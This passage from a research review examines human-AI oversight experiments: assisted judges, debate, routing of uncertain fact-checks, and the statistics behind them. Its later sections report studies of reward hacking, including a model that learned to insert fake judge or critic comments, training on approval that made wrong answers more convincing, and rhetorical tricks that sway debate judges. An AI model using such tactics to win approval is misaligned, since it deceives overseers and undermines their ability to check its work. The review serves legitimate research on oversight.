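| AI right on | Assisted accuracy | Compared with unaided judges (points) | Compared with the AI alone (points) |
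|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | −4 | +21 |
| 50% | 60% | +5 | +10 |
| 75% | 71% | +16 | −4 |
| 90% | 78% | +23 | −12 |

As the AI becomes more accurate, assisted judges compare better with unaided judges but worse with the AI alone. They beat both only when the AI answers between 39% and 68% of questions correctly. In practice, people would probably defer more to an AI they knew was better, so the real changes would be less regular than this.

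The same reversal appears in calculations from a larger experiment. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to classify book and beer reviews as positive or negative, or to answer questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. Some worked alone, and others saw an AI's answer, confidence and explanation. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the data from 1,621 people and separated the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

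| Task | AI right on | Change where AI was right (points) | Change where AI was wrong (points) | Overall change (points) | Overall change if AI were right on half (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 84% | +6.3 | −10.9 | +3.5 | −2.3 |
| Beer reviews | 84% | +11.3 | −13.2 | +7.4 | −1.0 |
| LSAT | 65% | +24.7 | −14.2 | +11.1 | +5.3 |

On both review tasks, the help that raised judges' accuracy would have lowered it if the AI had been right only half the time. On the LSAT questions, the help would have lowered their accuracy only if the AI had been right less than 37% of the time.

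Assisted people beat both the AI and unaided people on all three tasks, as Bansal and colleagues had reported. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample, this advantage held for the reviews but not for the LSAT, where it was 4.2 points (95% interval −2.1 to 9.9). The LSAT task had only 20 questions, and the AI was wrong on seven of them.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

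People in Study 1 could not check the AI's claims against another source. In Study 2, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes to research each of 48 questions online. Everyone first read GPT-4's argument for its preferred answer, which was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the freelancers also got a list of points to investigate, written by the same model.

People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. The list slightly lowered accuracy among the 67 people in the first wave (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). It made no detectable difference among the 39 in the second wave, who earned a bonus for every correct answer. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to help.

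People became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong and even when they were paid for accuracy. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. But online searches may also turn up misleading evidence on the questions that an AI gets wrong. Randomly assigning some people to do the same research without seeing the AI's answer would distinguish between the two explanations.

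The researchers also recruited ten people to work without any AI, but did not assign them randomly. They averaged 73%, with a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 82%. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation of the scores was 12 points in this group and 4 among people who saw the AI's argument without the list. Anyone who copied the AI every time would score exactly 75%, so the narrower spread suggests that people relied heavily on it. The AI may have helped weak participants and held back strong ones, but ten people are too few to tell.

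### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

An earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), had a more encouraging result. People answered two sets of multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot. One set came from academic and professional exams. The other was about stories of around 5,000 words, with a limit of five minutes per question.

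| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Assisted people | 75% | 77% |

Five people worked on each set. The researchers left out the one with the highest unaided accuracy (84% on the exams and 89% on the stories) because the experiment was meant to study people who know less than the AI. But leaving out the people who least needed help also makes the help look more useful.

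The remaining four people answered the same 100 questions with assistance. The standard error of their assisted accuracy on the exams would be 2.2 points if all their answers were independent and 4.3 points if all four were always right or wrong together. Their 10-point lead over the AI is more than twice the larger figure, so it would probably hold on new questions, but four people are a very small sample for generalising to new judges. They also learned the correct answer after every question, as Michael and colleagues' judges did.

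It is less clear that these people were good at evaluating the AI. Suppose someone knows the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25, or 57%, as in the experiment. If they instead accept the AI's answer whenever they don't know, and the AI is right on 66% of those questions, they score 81%. Even if it is right on only 57% of them, they score 75%, the accuracy Bowman and colleagues observed. A person can therefore score higher than both the AI alone and their own unaided accuracy without noticing an AI mistake on any question they couldn't already answer.

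Recchia and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation in the original data. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong (p = 0.013). A replication showed the same pattern, although the story questions did not. One would expect this pattern if people gained mostly from quick deference and not from careful cross-examination. However, hard questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers, and the tests treat about 400 answers from four people as independent.

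If the explanation is right, the benefit will shrink as AI systems gain nearly all the knowledge their overseers have. Recchia and colleagues chose specialised questions for their own experiments partly to rule out this strategy.

Riedl and Weidmann are more optimistic. In their main data set, 667 people answered maths, physics and moral reasoning questions, and those who worked with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. People improved even on questions that their AI "could not solve alone". But the paper applies this label to any question the AI got right in at most half of its test runs, so the AI may have given some people the correct answer in conversation, as GPT-3.5 did in 20 of the 72 sessions above.

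### When a mixed model fails to fit

Study 1 also illustrates a practical problem with the analysis recommended for such experiments. Recchia and colleagues had preregistered mixed-effects models with random effects for both participants and questions, but some of these models failed to converge and others gave a singular fit. They reported this and added simpler models without random effects, which treated all the readings as independent.

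To fit a mixed model, a program searches for the effects and variances that make the data most probable. "Failed to converge" means the program couldn't confirm that it had found the best values, so its estimates may be wrong. "Singular fit" usually means that the best estimate of some variance is zero. When the variance for participants is estimated as zero, it's usually because the data contain too little information about how much people differ, not because everyone is equally good at the task.

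Four readings per person give little information about how much people differ in accuracy. If people's true accuracy averages 71% with a standard deviation of 5 points, its variance is 0.0025. Luck alone gives scores on four questions a standard deviation of about 23 points, or a variance of 0.05. The program has to separate the small variance from the large one. With 192 people, its estimate of the small variance has a standard error of 0.006 to 0.007, more than twice the true value, and will be zero about a third of the time. Adding a random effect for questions, each with only four readings, makes the estimation even harder.

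The most reliable remedy is to collect more readings from each judge. With 48 readings from each of the 192 people, the standard error in this example would fall to about 0.0007, and an estimate of zero would be very rare. Even 16 people with 48 readings each, the same total as in Study 1, would produce a zero only about 15% of the time. In Study 2, where everyone answered 48 questions, the model estimated nonzero variance both between people and between questions, and the variance between questions was almost nine times as large as that between people. Only the variance between topics was estimated as zero, and there were just four topics.

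In the Study 2 model, people with the list of points improved less than the others (p = 0.010), but a t-test on each person's average improvement gave p = 0.09. Although the model fit, it was the wrong one because it had random intercepts but no random slopes, so it ignored differences between people in how much they improved. Its standard error was 0.060, compared with about 0.094 for the t-test.

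If the data have already been collected, a Bayesian model with weakly informative priors is often the best option. A prior specifies which values are plausible before the data are considered, and a weakly informative one rules out only absurd values. The program averages over all plausible variances instead of picking the single best one, so a variance can't be estimated as zero. Riedl and Weidmann used this approach successfully with only three unaided answers from most participants, though they make no claims about individual people. The choice of prior can still matter. They found that people who consider what the AI knows gain more from working with it, but the 95% interval for this effect excluded zero with their main prior and included it with a wider one.

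Two-way clustered standard errors avoid estimating these variances at all. The analyst fits an ordinary regression and then calculates

variance of the effect = variance clustered by judge + variance clustered by case − variance with independent readings

The subtraction avoids double counting, as in the DBM method. This works well with many judges and cases, such as the 192 of each in Study 1, but would be unreliable with Bowman and colleagues' four judges.

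A randomisation test needs even fewer assumptions. To test the effect of showing both arguments, the analyst would randomly relabel the 192 people as having seen the arguments or not, keeping each person's four readings together. The analyst would then recalculate the difference in accuracy and repeat the process thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these differences at least as large as the observed one. The result applies to the questions that people answered. This test can't compare people with the AI alone, because nobody randomly assigned sessions to people or to the AI.

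Dropping the random effects can make p-values too small or too large, and either error could occur in Khan and colleagues' balanced design. The increase in accuracy in Study 1 is large enough to remain significant in either case. The lack of a significant benefit from reading both arguments is less certain.

### Evidence from many experiments

Recchia and colleagues' result is typical of research on people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by roughly 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

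The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Both patterns appeared in one experiment, which used an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

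A problem in the individual studies carries over to the meta-analysis. It weights studies by how precisely they measured variation between participants, regardless of how many cases they used, which ranged from 15 to 500. Comparing assisted judges with the better of the people alone and the AI alone also sets the standard slightly too high when those two are close. If a group of people and an AI are equally accurate, and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the higher score will overstate accuracy by 1.7 points on average. This bias is too small to explain the large shortfall where the AI was clearly better.

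Newer AI systems have not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature on generative AI and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so more than 90% can't show whether the person added anything. In those 171, people with AI fell short of the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 after outliers were removed.

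Statistically combining separate human and AI judgments has a better record, according to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). But it achieved little in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which tested tasks closer to oversight, including detecting deception. Using the AI's answer unless confidence ratings favoured the human one raised accuracy from 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone to 69.3%, a difference far too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached about 78%.

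Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points where the AI was wrong (p = 0.213). The researchers interpret this as a sign of over-reliance, but accuracy did not fall where the AI was wrong, and the difference between the two gains is not significant (p ≈ 0.11, calculated from the published figures).

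## A fact-checking assistant tested over three rounds

Xu and colleagues gave people the questions their AI was least confident about. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had earlier tried the same idea on fact-checking, with more success. Their large experiment tested one assistant with both new and practised judges.

The cases were 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct. The judges were online workers who had no special skill in fact-checking but could search the web. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, so their remaining errors may be harder to find.

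The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that gave that verdict. There were two possible verdicts, so confidence could range from 0.5 to 1.

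### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

In the first round, people checked all 1,918 sentences without help. They were right 75.1% of the time on average, and the AI was right 87.7% of the time. Taking a majority vote among the roughly five people who checked each sentence raised accuracy only to 80.6%.

People can still improve on the AI if they handle only the sentences it finds difficult. In confidence-based routing, the AI's verdict stands when its confidence is above a threshold, and people decide the rest. The combined accuracy is

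AI accuracy + share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI accuracy on the sentences sent)

Jain and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.62, which sent 280 sentences (14.6%) to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and the people's majority vote was right on 71.3%. Using the majority vote for these sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, a significant improvement (p = 0.012). Routing worked because the AI's accuracy fell sharply when its confidence was low and people's accuracy fell less.

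The gain amounts to about 30 sentences, and some of it may be luck, because the researchers chose 0.62 from among the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on these same 1,918 sentences. Suppose people and the AI were really equally accurate at every confidence level up to 0.75, and disagreed on 40% of the 611 sentences in that range. No threshold in the range would truly help, but an experimenter who tried them all and kept the best would see an average gain of about 12 sentences, and a gain of 30 or more about 5% of the time. The reported p-value isn't corrected for this search. The bias is probably smaller than in this example, because the AI did better than people between 0.62 and 0.75.

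Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate data for choosing the threshold. The same threshold worked again in their third round, where routing with new unaided judgments reached 90.3%. The earlier result is therefore unlikely to be due to luck in the first group's answers, but the third round reused the same sentences and AI verdicts.

Two later studies chose their thresholds on one set of questions and tested them on another. Xu and colleagues chose theirs on 40% of their questions, and the gain on the other 60% was the 0.4 points described earlier. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 human judgments on eight sets of safety-related questions and tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human help. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, picked after seeing the test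 results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of people alone or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

The possible gain was much larger than that. Unaided people were right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 12.7% of Shi and colleagues' questions, so a rule that sent exactly those questions to people would have added 12.7 points to the AI's accuracy. But confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were. On Xu and colleagues' deception questions, the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

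Most of the later tasks were very different from fact-checking, so these failures don't mean that the earlier result was a fluke. The most similar were factual questions that people could research online. On those, the best of Shi and colleagues' three routing rules raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Gemini 3 Flash, which was right 89.2% of the time alone, the best rule added only 0.4 percentage points.

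### Nine ways to display the same assistant

In the second round, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were difficult for it. Ten separate groups checked sentences, one unaided and the others seeing different parts of the AI's output. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences below the threshold.

One display had only the search results, and another added the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Six others showed different combinations of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The ninth was a one-turn debate, with two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

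The table gives three of the ten groups. The last figure in it is calculated from the others.

| Display | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

A caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the statistical results use 67.3%, which also fits the breakdown by whether the AI got the sentence right.

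Evidence without a verdict helped people when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but caused severe over-reliance when it was wrong. People also over-relied on the AI when they saw reasoning and verdicts with confidence, or an overall verdict with confidence.

The results don't establish that a verdict is safe when shown alone. Its effect on the sentences the AI got wrong was not statistically significant, but the effect of a verdict with confidence only just reached significance (p = 0.042). None of the displays with nonsignificant effects, including the verdict alone, was far enough from the threshold to establish a difference from the verdict with confidence, and the paper doesn't compare those two displays directly on these sentences.

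The advantage of evidence may arise because people think more carefully without a verdict to follow, or because the evidence is often sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by the AI's final verdict, which people in the evidence group never saw, and acknowledge that sorting by the quality of the evidence would be better. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by having fact-checkers rate the evidence first.

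The researchers also scored "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, so a display could raise measured accuracy by making people more willing to give a definite answer, without improving their judgment. Reporting how often each group chose that option would show whether this happened. Every display made people slower, so an overseer with a fixed budget might do better to hire more unaided people.

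The debate group had the lowest accuracy of the ten groups, at 64.9%, though this was not significantly below the unaided group. Debate didn't cause over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the AI was right. People may have ignored the debate because it had twice as much text as the next longest display. The AI also had no training in arguing for both sides, so this result is weak evidence against debate in general.

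Paying people for accuracy did not solve over-reliance on the AI. In a further test, people earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. Unaided people's accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = 0.049). But people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided people with the same bonus.

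Newer assistants seem to have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues showed people three answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and without saying how confident the AI was. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, majority votes were right 20.6% of the time with this help and 36.7% without it. When the AI's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another. Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational because they can't confirm from their records that they assigned people to conditions at random.

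### One significant gain in nine comparisons

The evidence display was the only one of the nine that raised overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023). Making nine comparisons increases the chance that at least one will appear significant by luck, and Jain and colleagues report no correction for this.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.21. This is too strict here because all nine comparisons use the same unaided group, so their results tend to be positively correlated. If the groups were equal in size and none of the displays had an effect, the chance that at least one would differ this much from the unaided group would be about 14%. Either way, the overall gain is no longer significant. The evidence that the two fullest displays caused over-reliance is stronger, because both p-values were below 0.001 and remain below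 0.01 when multiplied by nine.

The bonus groups provide a second test of the evidence display with different people. Accuracy was 72.4% with evidence and 68.9% without (p = 0.35). The 3.5-point gain is smaller than the original 6 points, as one would expect if the researchers had noticed the display partly because its first result was lucky. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 9, so the second test neither confirms nor contradicts the first.

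The statistical model is a smaller concern. It has a random intercept for each participant, which is enough to account for differences between people in the overall comparison. Each person saw only one display, so the intercept covers both general ability and any special aptitude for using that display. But the model has no random effects for sentences, so the p-value supports only a claim about new people checking these same 280 sentences.

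Because all the groups worked on the same set, what matters is how much a display's benefit varies from one sentence to another. In the invented example with 20 judges and 30 cases, the case-by-condition variance was 0.02. With 280 sentences, that variance contributes

2 × 0.02 / 280 = 0.00014

to the variance of the effect, equivalent to a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. With ten topics instead of 280 sentences, the contribution would be 6.3 points.

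The published result for the evidence display implies a standard error of about 2.6 points. Variances add, so including the variation between sentences raises the standard error to √(2.6² + 1.2²), or 2.9 points, and the p-value from 0.023 to about 0.04. Making nine comparisons weakens the finding much more than omitting this variation does. But if several of the 280 sentences came from the same chatbot answer, they would count as fewer independent cases and the correction would be larger.

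### What changed when the judges had practice

In the third round, Jain and colleagues tested unaided judges and three of the displays on all 1,918 sentences. They opened the study to everyone who had taken part before. Unaided judges averaged 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult sentences, they averaged 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second round.

Search results with evidence no longer made a detectable difference. The fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). A natural interpretation is that evidence had helped beginners with tasks they later learned to do themselves, such as finding a reliable source, while the misleading parts of the output could still cause errors among people who had become good at the task.

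If so, a study in which each person takes part for an hour can give the wrong answer for people who check AI outputs every day. Its result applies to beginners, such as the volunteers who each judged a single debate about an unfamiliar technology. An assistant that helps in the first hour could be useless by the tenth, or a complicated one could become useful only after people learn how to question it. Experimenters need to follow the same judges over several sessions and report the effect of assistance in each.

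Other things besides practice changed between rounds, though. People chose whether to return, and those who did may already have been more capable or more interested. Some had used the assistant in the second round and could have learned from it, so even the "unaided" group included people who had used AI help. Some had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. People could take part in more than one third-round condition and could see sentences they had already checked, without the washout period that radiologists would use. Comparing returning participants with their own earlier results would at least remove the effect of who came back.

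The loss of the benefit is also less certain than it looks. In the third round, combined accuracy was 89.7% when individual unaided judgments replaced the AI's uncertain verdicts, and 89.9% when judgments made with evidence replaced them. Since only 280 of the 1,918 sentences went to people, evidence appears to have raised accuracy on those sentences by one or two points, compared with 6 points in the second round. The difference between these gains has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Both rounds are consistent with a constant benefit of two or three points.

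The finding that the fullest display did harm needs similar caution. This time the statistical model had a random intercept for each conversation but none for participants, the reverse of the second round's omission. The published result implies a standard error of 1.4 points. If sentences contribute another 1.2 points, as above, and differences between people contribute 0.6, the standard error becomes about 1.9 points and the p-value about 0.04, before any correction for testing three displays. The 0.6 figure assumes 400 people per group and a standard deviation of 8 points in true accuracy.

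### Majority votes and individual accuracy

Jain and colleagues report some results for the average person and others for a majority vote. Assistance can improve accuracy on one measure and worsen it on the other. Individual accuracy shows whether assistance helps a typical judge, while majority accuracy shows whether it improves the final label when an organisation pays several people to judge each case.

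Suppose three unaided people each have a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If all three copy an AI that is right 75% of the time, each person's accuracy rises by 5 points. But the majority's accuracy falls by 3.4 points, also to 75%, because all three make the same mistakes and voting can't correct them.

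Shi and colleagues found a less extreme version of this on 1,227 questions about different cultures.

| Help | Individual accuracy | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 71.0% |
| Three candidate answers | 66.9% | 71.6% |
| Task split into subtasks, mostly with AI answers filled in | 68.9% | 72.8% |

The assistants raised individual accuracy by 7 to 9 points but the accuracy of majority votes by less than 2. An organisation that already collects three judgments per question would therefore gain little from either assistant, while one that relies on a single person could gain a lot.

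The two measures also need different statistics. A majority vote combines several readings into one answer per case, and analyzing only those answers can't show how much the result would vary with different people. Shi and colleagues' intervals for majority votes account only for variation in the questions. For individual accuracy, they resampled both questions and participants, so those results are also relevant to new judges. Intervals for majority votes could cover new judges too if people were resampled and the votes recounted each time.

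Panels must also be the same size in every condition. If people are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 84% of the time and a majority of seven 93%. Shi and colleagues almost compared panels of different sizes on one dataset, where old records had accidentally given the unaided condition about seven answers per question while the assisted conditions had about three. This difference reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On the questions about cultures, their software also rejected 26% of unaided answers because of formatting, but almost none from the subtask condition. That error accounted for most of the apparent benefit of splitting the task.

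These issues affect the fact-checking study's best-known result, that routing reached 91.3% accuracy with evidence-assisted people and 89.3% with unaided people. Both figures use majority votes, but the assisted panels averaged 6.4 people per sentence and the unaided panels 5.3. The assisted judgments also came from a later session open to people who had practised, while the unaided ones came from the first round. When the researchers collected equal numbers of both kinds of judgment per sentence in the third round, routing reached 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without.

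## Which radiology methods carry over to oversight experiments and which do not

Radiology's standard analyses allow for variation between judges and between cases, but few oversight experiments do. The table below compares two radiology studies with seven oversight experiments. The last row covers *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, in which Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks can win a debate. Each of 369 people read one AI debate and decided which of two suspects had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a style, such as heavy jargon or extra length, that exploits a common bias.

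| Experiment | Judges | Cases | Final readings per judge | Design | Random factors | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Dyke and colleagues (MRI) | 5 | 114 patients | 228 | Crossed | Judges and cases | Other kind of MRI |
| Kwon and colleagues (ultrasound) | 6 | 258 examinations | 516 | Crossed | Judges and cases | No AI |
| Michael and colleagues (debate) | 19 | About 54 stories in human debates | About 22 | Partly crossed | Judges, in a secondary check | Consultancy |
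| Khan and colleagues (debate) | 21 | 47 questions | About 45 | Partly crossed, balanced | Apparently none | Consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues (debate and consultancy) | 172 | 100 claims on 10 topics | 1 | Nested | Judges | Judge's own first answer |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 | 192 | 192 questions | 4 | Partly crossed | Judges | AI alone |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 2 | 106 | 48 questions | 48 | Judges nested in conditions | Judges and cases, intercepts only | Research without a list |
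| Tufano and colleagues (code review) | 29 | 12 programs | 2 or 3 | Partly crossed | None | No AI |
| Liu and colleagues (debate) | 369 | 68 debates on 4 stories | 1 | Nested | Judges | Debate without the tricks |

In the partly crossed designs, judges share some cases, but nobody judges the same case in two conditions. Of the seven oversight experiments, only Study 2 used a model with random factors for both judges and cases, and even that model had no random slopes.

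### What carries over

Much of radiology's approach carries over with little change. Analysts can treat judges and cases as two random factors, using either the OR method or a mixed-effects model with random slopes. Researchers can use the variances from a pilot to decide how large a study to run, and can declare beforehand whether their conclusion will cover new judges, new cases or both. They can also use a noninferiority test to show that a cheaper form of help is nearly as good as an expensive one. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference to AI judges, but a developer who wants to save money by dropping them also needs to know how large a loss the data rule out.

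Liu and colleagues' experiment shows why the cases need as much attention as the judges. People were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second (p < 0.001). Each story had the same speaking order in all its versions, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the 22-point gap compares one pair of stories with another. The paper attributes the gap to speaking order, but the second pair of stories may have been harder. Swapping the order within each story would help separate these two explanations, whereas recruiting more people would not.

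Experimenters can handle some of the differences between the two fields by changing the design. They can show judges the same debate transcripts instead of giving each judge a different debate, match comments by meaning when a flaw has no location, and follow judges over several sessions as they gain practice. The problems below are harder because they limit what even a large, well-analysed experiment can show.

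### No sample of future AI systems

An experiment with one AI model gives no statistical basis for a claim about another model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* shows how much results can depend on the choice of models. It tested five pairs of AI models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles. It scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers.

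| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

A researcher would have reported a large benefit after testing only the first pair and no benefit after testing only the last. If the five pairs were a random sample, the average gain would be 9 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 19. The 95% interval for the result of a single new pair would run from −14 to 32, which is too wide to be useful.

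Even that calculation is optimistic, because nobody chose these pairs at random. One model appears in two of them, and three of the ten places go to models from a single family's latest generation. More importantly, next year's hospital patients will resemble this year's, but next year's AI models will probably be more capable than any in today's experiments. Testing more current models would support conclusions about the population they were sampled from, but applying those conclusions to future models would still be extrapolation.

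The alternative is to find out why debate helps with some models and not others, then use the explanation to predict the next result. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The paper calls this a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026), an update with an added maths task, instead describes the condition as the judge being above a certain level of capability. There are too few pairs to tell which explanation is right. Researchers could test both by writing down what each predicts for a new pair before running the experiment.

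### Models that learn what convinces the judge

Unlike a tumour on a scan, a language model can learn what its judges overlook if developers train it on the judges' approval. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises this concern about using AI systems for safety research. Training discourages the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss.

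Suppose judges in an experiment accept 5% of wrong answers. If a model that can't solve a problem makes 20 independent attempts and keeps the one the judge likes best, the chance that the judge accepts it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A larger experiment would measure the 5% more precisely, but that rate still wouldn't predict what happens after training.

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed with human evaluators that training a model on human approval made its answers more convincing without making them more correct. After this kind of training on question answering, evaluators' false-positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, according to tianpan.co's *LLM-as-Judge Adversarial Failures* (2026). An experiment on the model's answers from before training would have badly underestimated how often people would accept wrong answers afterward.

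Debate might prevent this, because a critic has an incentive to expose whatever tricks the model learns. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a Gemini model on hard maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read only the proposed solution. In debate, the model that wrote the solution also played a critic, which earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

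Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, and 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of solutions. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then stayed high, while the baseline peaked at 72.6%. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result.

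The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (Wells and colleagues, 2026), the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language. In longer debates, it first agreed with a solution and then condemned it in the final turn. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, while the accuracy of the solutions themselves kept rising. This comes from a single training run per protocol, but it suggests that a judge's accuracy and the quality of the resulting model can move in opposite directions.

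Researchers can study optimisation with fewer resources by generating many answers and keeping the one the judge prefers. *Debate with self-play best of n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) did this with up to 20 answers per question. This selection made answers more likely to win the judge's approval but less likely to be correct, and adding a critic removed the effect. The study used only ten programming questions, so the result is weak evidence about other questions.

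These experiments all used AI judges, because training takes far more verdicts than people can provide. Liu and colleagues' study gives some idea of how people respond. They applied the rhetorical tricks equally to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that shifted at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. This selection is a mild form of optimisation against a judge. Real training could find stronger tricks, although it might produce ones that work on AI judges and not on people.

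The interval for the 8.6-point shift does not account for variation between stories. If the shift varied across stories with a standard deviation of about 7 points, the result would no longer be statistically significant. The estimated effects for all four types of trick were in the same direction, between 7 and 11 points, but those estimates come from the same four stories.

Radiology's methods still work on a trained model's outputs. An experimenter can collect outputs at several stages of training, have people judge them with and without assistance, and see whether the benefit shrinks as training continues. Each estimate applies to new outputs from the model at that stage, and only the trend across stages gives any indication of what further training would do.

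### Substitutes for the missing answers

Measuring accuracy in oversight research requires knowing the right answers, but oversight matters most when nobody knows them. As a substitute, researchers can score judgments against answers they know but hide from the judges, the opinions of expert panels, or outcomes that become known later.

Bowman and colleagues proposed hiding the answers from participants and using tasks on which specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems fail. If non-specialists with AI help can match the specialists, the same method might also help specialists with questions beyond their own ability.

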